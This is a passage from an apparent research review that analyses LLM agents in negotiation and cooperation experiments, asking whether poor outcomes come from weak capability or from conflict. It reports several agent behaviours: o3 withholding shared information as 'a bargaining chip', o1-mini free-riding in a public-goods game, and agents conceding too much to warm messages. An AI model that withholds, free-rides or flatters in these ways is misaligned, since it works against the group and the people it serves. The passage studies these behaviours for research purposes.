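The first part, inference, is how much the agent gains from having correct probabilities instead of its own guesses. The second, uncertainty, is how much more it gains from knowing the type for certain. The third, control, is how far it still falls short once it knows the type.

In an invented example, an agent gains 10 points without help, 9.4 when given the correct probabilities and 10.2 when told the type, while the planner gains 20. Of the 10-point gap between the unaided agent and the planner, inference accounts for −0.6 points, uncertainty for 0.8 and control for 9.8. Zhang and colleagues found these proportions for GPT-4o-mini.

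| | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

(For every model here except Claude Opus 4.6, one share is worked out from the other two, since each row adds up to 100.)

A negative share for inference means that the agent did worse when given the correct probabilities. The negative share for control seems stranger, since it means that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the ideal planner once it knew the program's type. Zhang and colleagues point out that their planner works with rounded values. A simpler reason is that the planner isn't told the type and has to work from probabilities, which gives an agent that knows the type an advantage. A control share near zero therefore doesn't mean that Grok 4.20 used its information perfectly. Similarly, 98 per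 cent probably understates GPT-4o-mini's difficulty, because the model lost to a planner that knew less.

### Was GPT-4o-mini bargaining hard?

In one published negotiation, GPT-4o-mini was a seller with a minimum price of 30.9, and the buyer could pay up to 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and ended the negotiation, explaining, "I cannot accept a price below my minimum threshold." A buyer might well have taken it for a tough seller.

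Tough sellers lose some sales because they hold out for more on the others, but GPT-4o-mini did not get more on the deals it made. It took 36 per cent of the gain on those deals, the lowest share of the 13 models and slightly less than the program that concedes 30 per cent at a time.

Another experiment makes hard bargaining an even less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 the counterpart's exact limit, urgency and stance. An agent that knows the buyer can pay 51.6 can ask for 51 and keep almost the whole gain. GPT-5 did roughly this, and its share of the gain (counting missed deals as zero) rose from 56 to 97 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 20 to 18 per cent, although it could report the counterpart's type almost perfectly when asked. It closed only about 59 per cent of possible deals, up from 54 per cent without the information.

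In a third version of the task, the agents acted as merchants and had to calculate their profit from the price, the resale value, the lot size and their costs. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66 per cent of these negotiations, yet 32.6 per cent of the deals it closed lost money. A hard bargainer might walk away that often but would have no reason to accept a loss.

All this points to a capability failure, but "control" identifies only where the failure occurred. The model may have misread a rule. In TERMS-Bench, the action "Reject" ends the whole negotiation, so a model that took it to mean turning down a single offer would keep ending negotiations by accident. When no deal was possible, GPT-4o-mini also ended every negotiation with "Reject", while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 6 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues count this as recognising that no deal exists, but misunderstanding "Reject"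 would produce the same behaviour. Researchers could test for this by asking the model what happens after it rejects an offer, or by renaming the action "Leave".

### Correct beliefs that barely help

The stronger models in TERMS-Bench also gained little from correct probabilities. Their own guesses may still have been poor, because even perfect reasoning may leave a wide range of possible limits, and knowing a counterpart's stance may not change the best offer. When GPT-5 was given everything about the counterpart except its limit, its share of the gain rose only from 56 to 64 per cent. The same information lowered GPT-4o-mini's share from 20 to 15 per cent.

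Some information made the agents do worse. All 13 models earned less from counterparts whose messages revealed their stance than from similar ones whose messages did not. When Zhang and colleagues removed all messages, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each took about 4 percentage points more of the gain in the deals they made. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much. If so, part of the problem was a tendency to be agreeable, which better inference would not fix.

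Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, looked more closely at what agents do with correct beliefs. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. An agent scores 0 for a deal as good as walking away and 1 for its ideal deal.

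| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The seller had evidently read the list, because informed agents soon identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. It then moved its offers towards what the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different models of car, the buyer got the option it wanted in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, and the seller did not recover the loss through a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

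Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents could not turn knowledge into strategy. Their results would also fit a seller that understood its position and preferred to please the customer. Neither explanation involves hostility, although the seller-informed condition had the most failed negotiations.

That increase in failures may be partly chance. Cosentino and colleagues ran the condition with no information in two experiments, and 13 per cent of negotiations failed in one and 5 per cent in the other. That gap is about as large as the rise from 13 to 22 per cent. If the scores cover only completed deals, as they do in the second experiment, counting each failure as zero would give the buyer about 0.57 when neither side is informed and 0.56 when only the seller is. The buyer's apparent benefit would disappear, and the seller's loss would grow.

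The second experiment added a planning template. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return and a concrete exchange. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. In the example Cosentino and colleagues describe, each side proposed a sensible exchange, but the two proposals interfered with each other.

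*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that a baseline bargaining agent improved substantially when explicitly instructed to reason about its opponent. The instruction supplied no facts about the opponent, so the agent may already have had usable beliefs that it wasn't consulting. The prompt may have worked better here than in the car sale because trading ten terms against one another takes more coordination than haggling over the price of a camera.

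### A ledger, then a plan

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a ledger. Twelve models each negotiated a job offer against copies of themselves, in a scenario from business-school courses. Before each message, a tracking step had the model update a private summary of both sides' offers, their concessions and what the other side seemed to want. In a further condition, a planning step then set a goal and tactics for the next message. Zhu and colleagues measured the total gain the two sides created together.

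| Models | Tracking alone | Tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Grok-4.1-Fast | Improved | Improved |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Improved | No clear change |
| Grok-3, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ERNIE-4.5 | No clear change | Improved |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Grok-4, Grok-3-Mini, o4-mini | No clear change | No clear change |

With both steps, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80 to 90 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, and Grok-3 from 85 to 96 per cent. Pairs of business students averaged 87 per cent. GPT-5 was already at 96 per cent, so it had little room to improve.

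The three models that improved with tracking alone had probably been losing track of something. But besides keeping a record, the tracking step prompts the model to consider what the other side values. The model also writes the summary itself and can get it wrong.

The planning step is even harder to interpret because its prompt gives the model both a method and a goal. It tells the model to seek "the highest feasible value" by giving up things that matter little to its own side and a lot to the other. The four models that improved only with planning may have lacked the idea of trading across issues, or they may have needed to be told to aim for a higher value.

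Zhu and colleagues' records suggest where a calculator might help, although they did not supply one. After each deal covering several issues, they checked whether the model had correctly calculated its own payoff. GPT-5.2 always did. GPT-4.1 was right 5 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 per cent, Grok-3 15 per cent and ERNIE-4.5 45 per cent, while every other model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. When the models negotiated with one another without the extra steps, those four were the only ones for which more than 1 per cent of deals were worse than walking away.

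We would expect this if wrong totals led models to accept losing deals, but weaker models may simply be worse at both calculating totals and rejecting losing deals. Among deals that benefited both sides, accurate models did not take a larger share of the gain. That comparison excludes losing deals, where a calculator would matter most.

### Commons games and Diplomacy

Help given to agents in commons games often changes more than their ability. The sentence that kept many weaker models' lakes from collapsing in GovSim, and again when Curvo and colleagues reran it, supplied both a calculation and a reason for restraint. Rehm gave groups the power to fine members for large catches, move fish between them and expel them. This raised the share of runs in which every member survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed everyone.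 A fine makes overfishing less profitable, so it would restrain even a selfish agent that understood the lake perfectly.

A cleaner experiment would give one group of fishing agents a tool that calculates next month's stock for any total catch they enter. A second group would get a tool that looks the same but only converts tons into pounds. Both groups would have a tool to consult before fishing, so a difference between them would more likely come from the forecast.

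In Diplomacy, the harness could keep a ledger of every promise a player had made or received and how long each was meant to last. This would go further than restoring one promise in a replayed turn. If Kimi-K2, playing France, still invaded Italy while the ledger listed the two countries' earlier agreement, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

### Side effects of help

Advice can change how aggressively an agent negotiates as well as how skilfully. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the strategic advice in GPT-5's prompt. The final advice was that GPT-5 should open aggressively and make smaller concessions as it neared its limit. On new negotiations, the revised prompt closed 38 per cent of the gap to the ideal planner, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by about 7 percentage points. An observer counting failed negotiations would have thought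 that the advice made GPT-5 more hostile.

Helping an agent in these ways also lengthens its prompt. In PieArena's negotiations over several issues, the tracking and planning steps lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating its own payoff from 80 to 57 per cent. The share of GPT-4.1's deals that were at least as good as walking away fell from 97 to 90 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra text overloaded the weaker models. Researchers can test this explanation by giving another group of agents the same amount of irrelevant text.

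When both sides receive help, as in the planning experiments, each agent also faces a partner that has been helped. A seller might get a better deal because it planned well or because the buyer's plan made the buyer easier to deal with. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by helping one side at a time or by using a fixed program as the partner.

An agent that does no better with help isn't necessarily hostile. The researchers may have helped with the wrong task, or the agent may not know how to use the help. GPT-4o-mini, for example, apparently didn't know how to use its counterpart's limit when it learned it. An agent may also need two kinds of help at once. Suppose it completes 20 per cent of good deals on its own, 22 per cent with a calculator, 23 per cent with a ledger and 80 per cent with both. A researcher who tested each aid only separately might conclude that the agent didn't want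 a deal.

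## Could the agents have reached the good outcome if they had tried?

Giving an agent a calculator or a ledger changes its abilities. Researchers can instead change only its aims, usually by instructing it to cooperate. If fishing agents empty a lake when their goal is to earn money, but preserve it when their goal is to look after the group, they probably had the skill to preserve it in both cases.

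A good outcome also has to be possible under the rules. To check this, researchers can write a program that plays the cooperative strategy perfectly and record its result, called the scripted ceiling. In GovSim's fishery, the ceiling is 120 tons of fish per agent over the year. The group planner that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed for their energy reserve and the ideal planner in TERMS-Bench serve a similar purpose. But a program never misreads a message or loses count, so its success doesn't show that a language model could do as well.

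To find out whether the agents could have reached the good outcome, researchers need the instructed-cooperation ceiling, which is the result the same models achieve when told to cooperate. If a program keeps the lake alive for 12 months and the instructed models keep it alive for only three under the same rules, the rules don't explain the nine-month difference.

### Ordinary and cooperative instructions

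| Result with ordinary instructions | Result with cooperative instructions | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The agents can cooperate, and do so without prompting |
| Bad | Good | The agents had the ability but not the aim, unless the instructions also taught them how |
| Bad | Bad | The agents can't reach the good outcome, or they disregard the instructions |
| Good | Bad | The instructions did harm, or the difference is chance |

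The last row is plausible. A fishing agent might interpret an instruction to cooperate as a call for sacrifice and hardly fish at all, and a negotiator might give away more than its side can spare.

Agents that reach the good outcome when told to cooperate must have been able to reach it, at least with that prompt. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agents may have lacked the ability or may not have tried. Their performance under cooperative instructions is therefore only a minimum estimate of what they can do.

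In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, the cooperative agents sustained their resource for all 12 rounds, which shows that the rules allowed this and that the models were capable of it. If their instructions were only to care about the group, they worked out a safe level of use themselves, but a prompt that described restraint in any detail may have helped them find it. The collapses among deliberately uncooperative agents show that bad aims are enough to ruin the resource, but agents with ordinary instructions may ruin one for other reasons.

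A good result under cooperative instructions also doesn't predict what agents will do under other instructions. *Capability Is Not Propensity* describes tests of seven models in scenarios about public deliberation. When the prompt subtly encouraged the models to leave things out, their scores for preserving dissenting views fell by 1.67 points on a five-point scale. And when agents have different owners, nobody can instruct them all to cooperate. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a framework for comparing mechanisms that might sustain cooperation among such agents.

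### Ten agents with nothing to lose by sharing

In the information-sharing game of Yadav and colleagues, agents are instructed to cooperate, the rules make cooperation easy, and a scripted strategy provides a ceiling on performance. The game contains 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data", each with a number attached. Each of the ten agents starts with its own set of pieces and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Completing a task earns $10,000, and the agent then receives a new one.

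The game lasts 20 rounds. An agent can request and send pieces and submit tasks as many times as it likes on its turn. A public directory lists which pieces each agent holds. Senders keep a copy of whatever they send, so they lose nothing by sharing. They earn nothing from it either, because the revenue goes to the agent that submits the task. The prompt sets the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and includes an instruction to cooperate to achieve it.

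The script requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. It requests pieces in one round and submits the task in the next, so each agent completes two tasks every two rounds:

10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 ÷ 2) = 200 tasks.

In practice, the script completed 204. As pieces spread, agents sometimes already held what a new task needed.

The rules allow a much higher total than 204, which is the most that agents can reach if they wait for requests. If every agent instead sent all its pieces to everyone else in the first round, everyone would hold all 100 pieces. Each agent could then submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, or 380 tasks across all agents. But 204 is still a reasonable standard, because the prompt tells agents that they must request information to get it.

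Yadav and colleagues did not run the game with neutral instructions, so every poor result came from agents that had been told to cooperate. A poor result could mean that the agents were unable to cooperate or that they ignored the instruction.

### Automating half of the exchange

To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every piece an agent lacked, from every agent listed as holding it. The agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks, so a low score should mean that they weren't sharing. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks, so a low score should mean that they were doing the job badly.

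| Tasks completed, as a share of the script's 204 | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

(Each figure is an average, usually over five runs, and all the models date from 2025.)

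Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a capability failure. Its agents did well once the software made their requests, while guaranteed replies didn't help them at all. They were evidently willing to share, since they truthfully answered 94 per cent of automated requests. Without automation, they truthfully answered only 66 per cent, which looks like withholding, but those requests may have been unclear or sent to the wrong agent.

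Gemini 2.5 Pro shared almost perfectly and lost a little by asking for pieces less efficiently than the script. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every version. o3 showed the opposite pattern to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It came close to the ceiling when the software shared for it but did very badly when it had to share for itself.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they didn't cooperate. In a summary for general readers, the researchers put it more strongly, writing that many of the models "refused" to help.

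### Why did automated requests make o3-mini worse?

o3-mini's results don't fit this reading. Without automation, it completed 103 tasks, and its agents did all the sharing that those tasks required. With automated requests it completed only 35. Its agents were therefore willing to share enough for at least 103 tasks, and the automation must have changed how they behaved. GPT-5-mini's output also halved when the software took over its requests.

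The software may have flooded the agents with requests. An agent that holds 10 of the 100 pieces lacks about seven of the eight that its two tasks need. With ten agents, each one therefore receives about seven requests a round, and more once several agents hold the same piece. The software sends unanswered requests again in the next round. Alternatively, o3-mini's agents may have shared more readily with partners that wrote their own messages and offered something in return.

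The agents also failed to submit many tasks for which they held all four pieces. With requests automated, o3 submitted only 43 per cent of these tasks, o3-mini 61 per cent and GPT-5-mini 71 per cent. With replies automated, all three submitted practically every one. Failing to submit a ready task costs the agent its own revenue as well as the group's, so neither selfishness nor spite explains it. If o3 had submitted every task that became ready, it would have completed about 73 instead of 31. Those 73 tasks would still be only 36 per cent of the ceiling, so poor sharing probably accounts for most, but not all, of o3's shortfall.

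A published example of an agent's prompt suggests one way this could happen. The agent has received the Q2 sales data twice, but the data are missing from its list of information it holds, and its instructions are to check that list before submitting. An agent that trusted the list would keep asking for data it already had. However, the example may be simplified, and a constant fault of this kind would also have stopped agents from submitting tasks when replies were automated.

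Neither version of the experiment tests whether a model can share. Automating the replies means the model doesn't have to read or answer requests, so o3's 95 per cent shows only that it can request and submit. To send a piece, an agent has to write the recipient's name, the piece's exact name and the number attached to it. If the agent copies the number wrongly, the game treats the piece as altered and halves the revenue from any task that uses it, just as if the sender had lied.

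In the same published example, two agents send different numbers for the Q2 sales data, 71 and 66, so at least one must be wrong. The recipient notes privately that one sender's value "seems degraded", and another agent warns everyone that some agents are sending degraded information. The example doesn't show whether the sender lied or made a copying error.

Researchers could test for these problems by adding a single action that sends every requested piece with the correct number. Agents that had failed to share because it was laborious would use this action, but unwilling agents would not.

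### Was it overload?

In other runs, GPT-4.1-mini completed 10 tasks in games of 10 rounds, 12 in games of 20 and 11 in games of 30, so its agents apparently got almost nothing done after the tenth round. Overload from the lengthening history is a likely cause. But o3 completed 15 per cent of the script's total in games of 10 rounds and 25 per cent in games of 30, so a longer history does not seem to have been its main problem.

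Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents to 20. This lengthens the directory and the public messages but should leave the number of requests per agent about the same. o3-mini went from 50 to 47 per cent of the script's total and o3 from 17 to 18 per cent, which suggests that these longer prompts did them little harm. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65 to 51 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's share roughly halved. (The paper reports a much steeper fall in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. But its figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, so they aren't comparable with its figures for ten.)

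So overload from long prompts is a good explanation for GPT-4.1-mini but a poor one for o3. The games with 20 agents didn't test whether a large number of incoming requests overloaded o3-mini, so that remains possible.

### What the agents wrote privately

Each agent wrote private thoughts as part of its turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out ambiguous phrases such as "wait for", since an agent that writes this may be waiting for a reply. They also counted words from trading and bargaining, although the game has no market.

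| | Thoughts about withholding, leverage or own tasks first | Trading terms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.9 |

o3 really does seem to have been bargaining. One of its agents wrote that a piece would be "a great bargaining chip". Bargaining could even make sense for a selfish agent here. Withholding a piece earns nothing directly, but a partner might send something useful to get it. When all ten agents hold out like this, everyone completes fewer tasks.

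The search is crude because it matches words regardless of their meaning. Its pattern "leverage", for example, would also match an agent planning to leverage its data to help a colleague. An agent that puts its own tasks first isn't necessarily uncooperative either, since every completed task adds to the group's revenue. But o3 scores so much higher than the other models that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

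The same evidence suggests the opposite for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues say that the thoughts confirm that the models they class as limited by cooperation chose deliberately, yet o3-mini's agents expressed such an intention in only about one in a thousand thoughts. The agents completed only 27 tasks per run in the runs the researchers analysed, so good performance does not explain why they expressed it so rarely.

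### Did the agents think that sharing had a cost?

An agent that bargains may still have misunderstood the game. The published prompt never mentions that senders keep a copy. It tells agents to use the sending action to "transfer" information, a word that could suggest the sender gives it up. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." The agent may have thought it would lose whatever it sent.

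The numbers attached to the pieces could mislead agents too. They don't affect revenue as long as agents copy them correctly, but the prompt doesn't explain this. The o3 agent with the bargaining chip noted that the piece had a value of 100, as if that were its price.

But the mistaken belief that sending a piece means losing it would justify only a little withholding. The chance that an agent's two current tasks need any particular piece is 1 − 0.96², or about 8 per cent. An agent that held this belief but wanted to help the group should therefore have kept back about one requested piece in 13. It might want to save pieces for future tasks, but the agent asking needs the piece now. o3's agents left about 40 per cent of requests without a truthful answer.

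Agents could also have noticed that they kept what they sent. In the published example, all four pieces that the agent has already sent to others are still on its list. Yadav and colleagues have further evidence against a misunderstanding: o3 performed almost perfectly when replies were automated, and it kept using the language of leverage from run to run. The near-perfect performance shows that o3 understood how to request and submit, but it could still have failed to realize that it kept what it sent. The language of leverage shows that it held pieces back deliberately, but not that it knew this was pointless.

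Researchers could easily settle this by asking each agent whether it would still have the Q4 sales data after sending them to a colleague, and by rerunning the game with one line added to the prompt: "You keep a copy of everything you send." If o3 then shared freely, its earlier bargaining came from a false belief. If it kept bargaining, it was putting its own tasks above the group's, which is conflict.

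### Steps, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the game. One added the list of explicit steps (request, send and submit), and another added the bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece shared. The third hid from each agent the other agents' earnings, the public system messages and its own earlier thoughts, in case these encouraged it to compete.

| Tasks completed, as a share of the script's 204 | No change | Steps | Bonus | Scoreboard hidden |
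|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

If the experiment with automation had classified the models correctly, the three it identified as uncooperative should have gained most from the bonus, but only o3 did. o3-mini gained more from the other two changes. GPT-5-mini gained most from the steps, which doubled its output. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it understood what to do and refused.

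Even o3's response to the bonus is mixed. Its output almost tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, but the number of tasks that became ready rose only from about 77 to 129 (output divided by the share of ready tasks that o3 submitted). The rest of the gain came from submitting 77 per cent of ready tasks instead of 45 per cent, even though the bonus paid agents only for sending pieces, not for submitting tasks. The bonus may have made o3 more attentive in general, or pieces may have arrived more regularly and been easier to keep track of.

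The explicit steps helped o3 and GPT-5-mini in different ways. With o3, they raised the number of ready tasks only from about 77 to 86, so most of the improvement came from submitting more of the tasks that were ready. GPT-5-mini was already submitting almost all its ready tasks, and the steps roughly doubled the number that became ready, so its agents must have requested or sent pieces more effectively.

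Hiding the scoreboard raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from 12 tasks to 25. Yadav and colleagues think seeing others' earnings may have made smaller models defensive or competitive. But this model's private thoughts contained almost no sign of competition, and hiding the scoreboard also shortened its prompt, which may explain the increase.

### Telling agents what to want and telling them what to do

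An instruction to cooperate often includes advice on how to do it. "Look after the group" gives a fishing agent an aim, but "Look after the group by taking no more than 10 tons" also gives it a catch limit that it may have been miscalculating. If the second instruction prevents overfishing, researchers can't tell whether the agent had lacked the aim or miscalculated the limit.

An experiment in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) shows the difference clearly. Four agents discuss a decision, such as which of three places to evacuate to. They all know some facts that favour a wrong answer. Each agent also knows a fact that the others don't, and together these unshared facts point to the right answer. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs, and none of them has anything to gain by hiding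 what it knows.

Groups of agents running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did poorly on three such problems, although a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 73 per cent of the time.

| Change | Correct choices after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Prompt asks agents to be very cooperative | 24% |
| Prompt mentions that agents have different information | 37% |
| Prompt tells agents to share all their information | 47% |
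| Each agent has to reveal all its facts at the start | 97% |

Asking the agents to cooperate more made almost no difference, so a lack of goodwill was probably not the problem. Describing the situation helped, and telling the agents what to do about it helped more. Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't mentioned. When they added an agent that summarised the discussion in each round, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, so forgetting is an unlikely cause.

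Less agreeable agents can even improve the result. When Li and colleagues told one of the four agents to dissent, accuracy rose to 49 per cent, apparently because the group no longer settled on an answer before sharing the missing facts. An observer who judged cooperation by tone would have rated the dissenting agent as less cooperative, even though it helped the group most.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses the term "selection" for the ability that GPT-4.1 seems to have lacked, which is identifying and sending the relevant evidence. The paper distinguishes this from whether the message format can carry the evidence and whether the recipient uses it correctly. An agent that selects badly looks secretive. Selection is much easier in Yadav and colleagues' game, because a proper request names the piece that the other agent needs. Bad selection is therefore a less plausible explanation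 for o3's behavior than it would be for GPT-4.1's.

To find out whether agents lack the aim or the strategy, researchers can vary the two separately. In the fishery, this would take four prompts:

| | No strategy | With strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal | "Earn as much as you can over the year." | The same, plus "The group can take half the fish each month without shrinking the stock." |
| Cooperative goal | "Maximise the group's total catch over the year." | The same, plus the sentence about half the fish |

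If the lake survives with both prompts in the right-hand column and neither in the left, the agents lacked the strategy. If it survives with both prompts in the bottom row and neither in the top, they lacked the aim. The sentence about half the fish is a fact about the lake, not an order, so a selfish agent can still ignore it.

The steps that doubled GPT-5-mini's output combine help with its own part of the job and an order to send information. Yadav and colleagues could separate these by rerunning the game with only the steps about requesting and submitting. If output still doubled, GPT-5-mini had needed that help. If the gain disappeared, the order to send had made the difference. Another run could then present sending as one option among several, to show whether GPT-5-mini only needed to be told that it could send information or had to be ordered to.

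## Do more capable models still fail, and is that conflict?

If agents produce bad outcomes because they cannot work out the right move, those outcomes should become rarer as models improve, and some have. The newest models that de Melo and colleagues tested almost always cooperated in the harmony game, where older ones often defected. The 2026 models in TERMS-Bench closed nearly every possible deal.

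Greater ability helps an agent with whatever it is trying to do. In the harmony game and in most negotiations, the good outcome also serves a selfish agent, so mistakes are the main obstacle. In a game that rewards selfishness, a selfish agent will do more harm as it improves, because it will find profitable defections it used to miss.

### Reasoning models that stopped contributing

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent before its members shared it equally. With all seven agents in one pool, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token it contributed.

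Agents also chose between two groups each round. In one, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
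| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

o1-mini's free-riding looks like conflict. One of its agents wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", although the prompt had set no goal. It was right about its own incentives, but a group of agents that all think this way ends up poorer. o1-mini's agents earned 39.8 tokens a round on average, and GPT-4o's earned 48.1.

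These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not show that reasoning makes models selfish. o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning, gave more when it reasoned more, though the highest setting had only one run. At the two lower settings, its agents tended to keep giving about 10 tokens whatever the others did. Giving 10 tokens is not the best choice for either a selfish agent or the group, so this looks more like a habit than a decision to free-ride.

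### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Later studies also found no general link between capability and cooperation. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 across eight models. The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Both companies' models were improving, so improvement alone cannot explain the opposite trends, which Affonso attributes to differences in training.

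Lack of strategic skill is also a poor explanation for GPT-5 Nano's defections, because all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in games that required only coordination. Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable because the large ones played only against fixed programs, once in each setting, while the small ones also played against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate, 71.5 per cent, but this may partly reflect its opponents.

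Giving a model more information can reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that in one game GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 per cent when it could see 80. Results without reasoning varied so much between runs that the paper describes an unstable collapse rather than systematic retaliation, though an observer might mistake the drop for a growing grudge.

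### When defection is the right answer

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns one extra point whatever the partner does.

The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. In games played only once, the five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off, so extended reasoning was not the cause.

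These defections are conflict, since each agent knowingly put its own score first. But they are weak evidence of a model's disposition, because even a model inclined to cooperate would have to defect to follow the instruction. Experiments that leave the goal open, like the one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, are better evidence of what a model does by default.

Tewolde and colleagues then kept the selfish instruction but changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation serve an agent's own interests. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games.

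| Rules | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past moves | 32% |
| The same, with a record of earlier partners' behaviour too | 23% |
| Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| A mediator that moves for any player who asks it to | 70% |
| Contracts that tie payments to moves | 80% |

A contract can make cooperation the selfish choice. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating still earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. The models had to draft such contracts and vote on them, so the better models evidently had the skill to cooperate and used it when cooperating served their instructions.

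Some of the newer models' failures do not fit this account. GPT-5.2 often did badly in a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together and neither gains by deserting a partner who joins the hunt. Even a selfish player, if competent, should want to hunt the stag together, although a cautious one may not try for fear of hunting alone.

### Groups of up to 256 agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models write complete strategies for three games. Software then played those strategies in groups of 4 to 256. Half the prompts asked for a "collective" strategy and half for an "exploitative" one.

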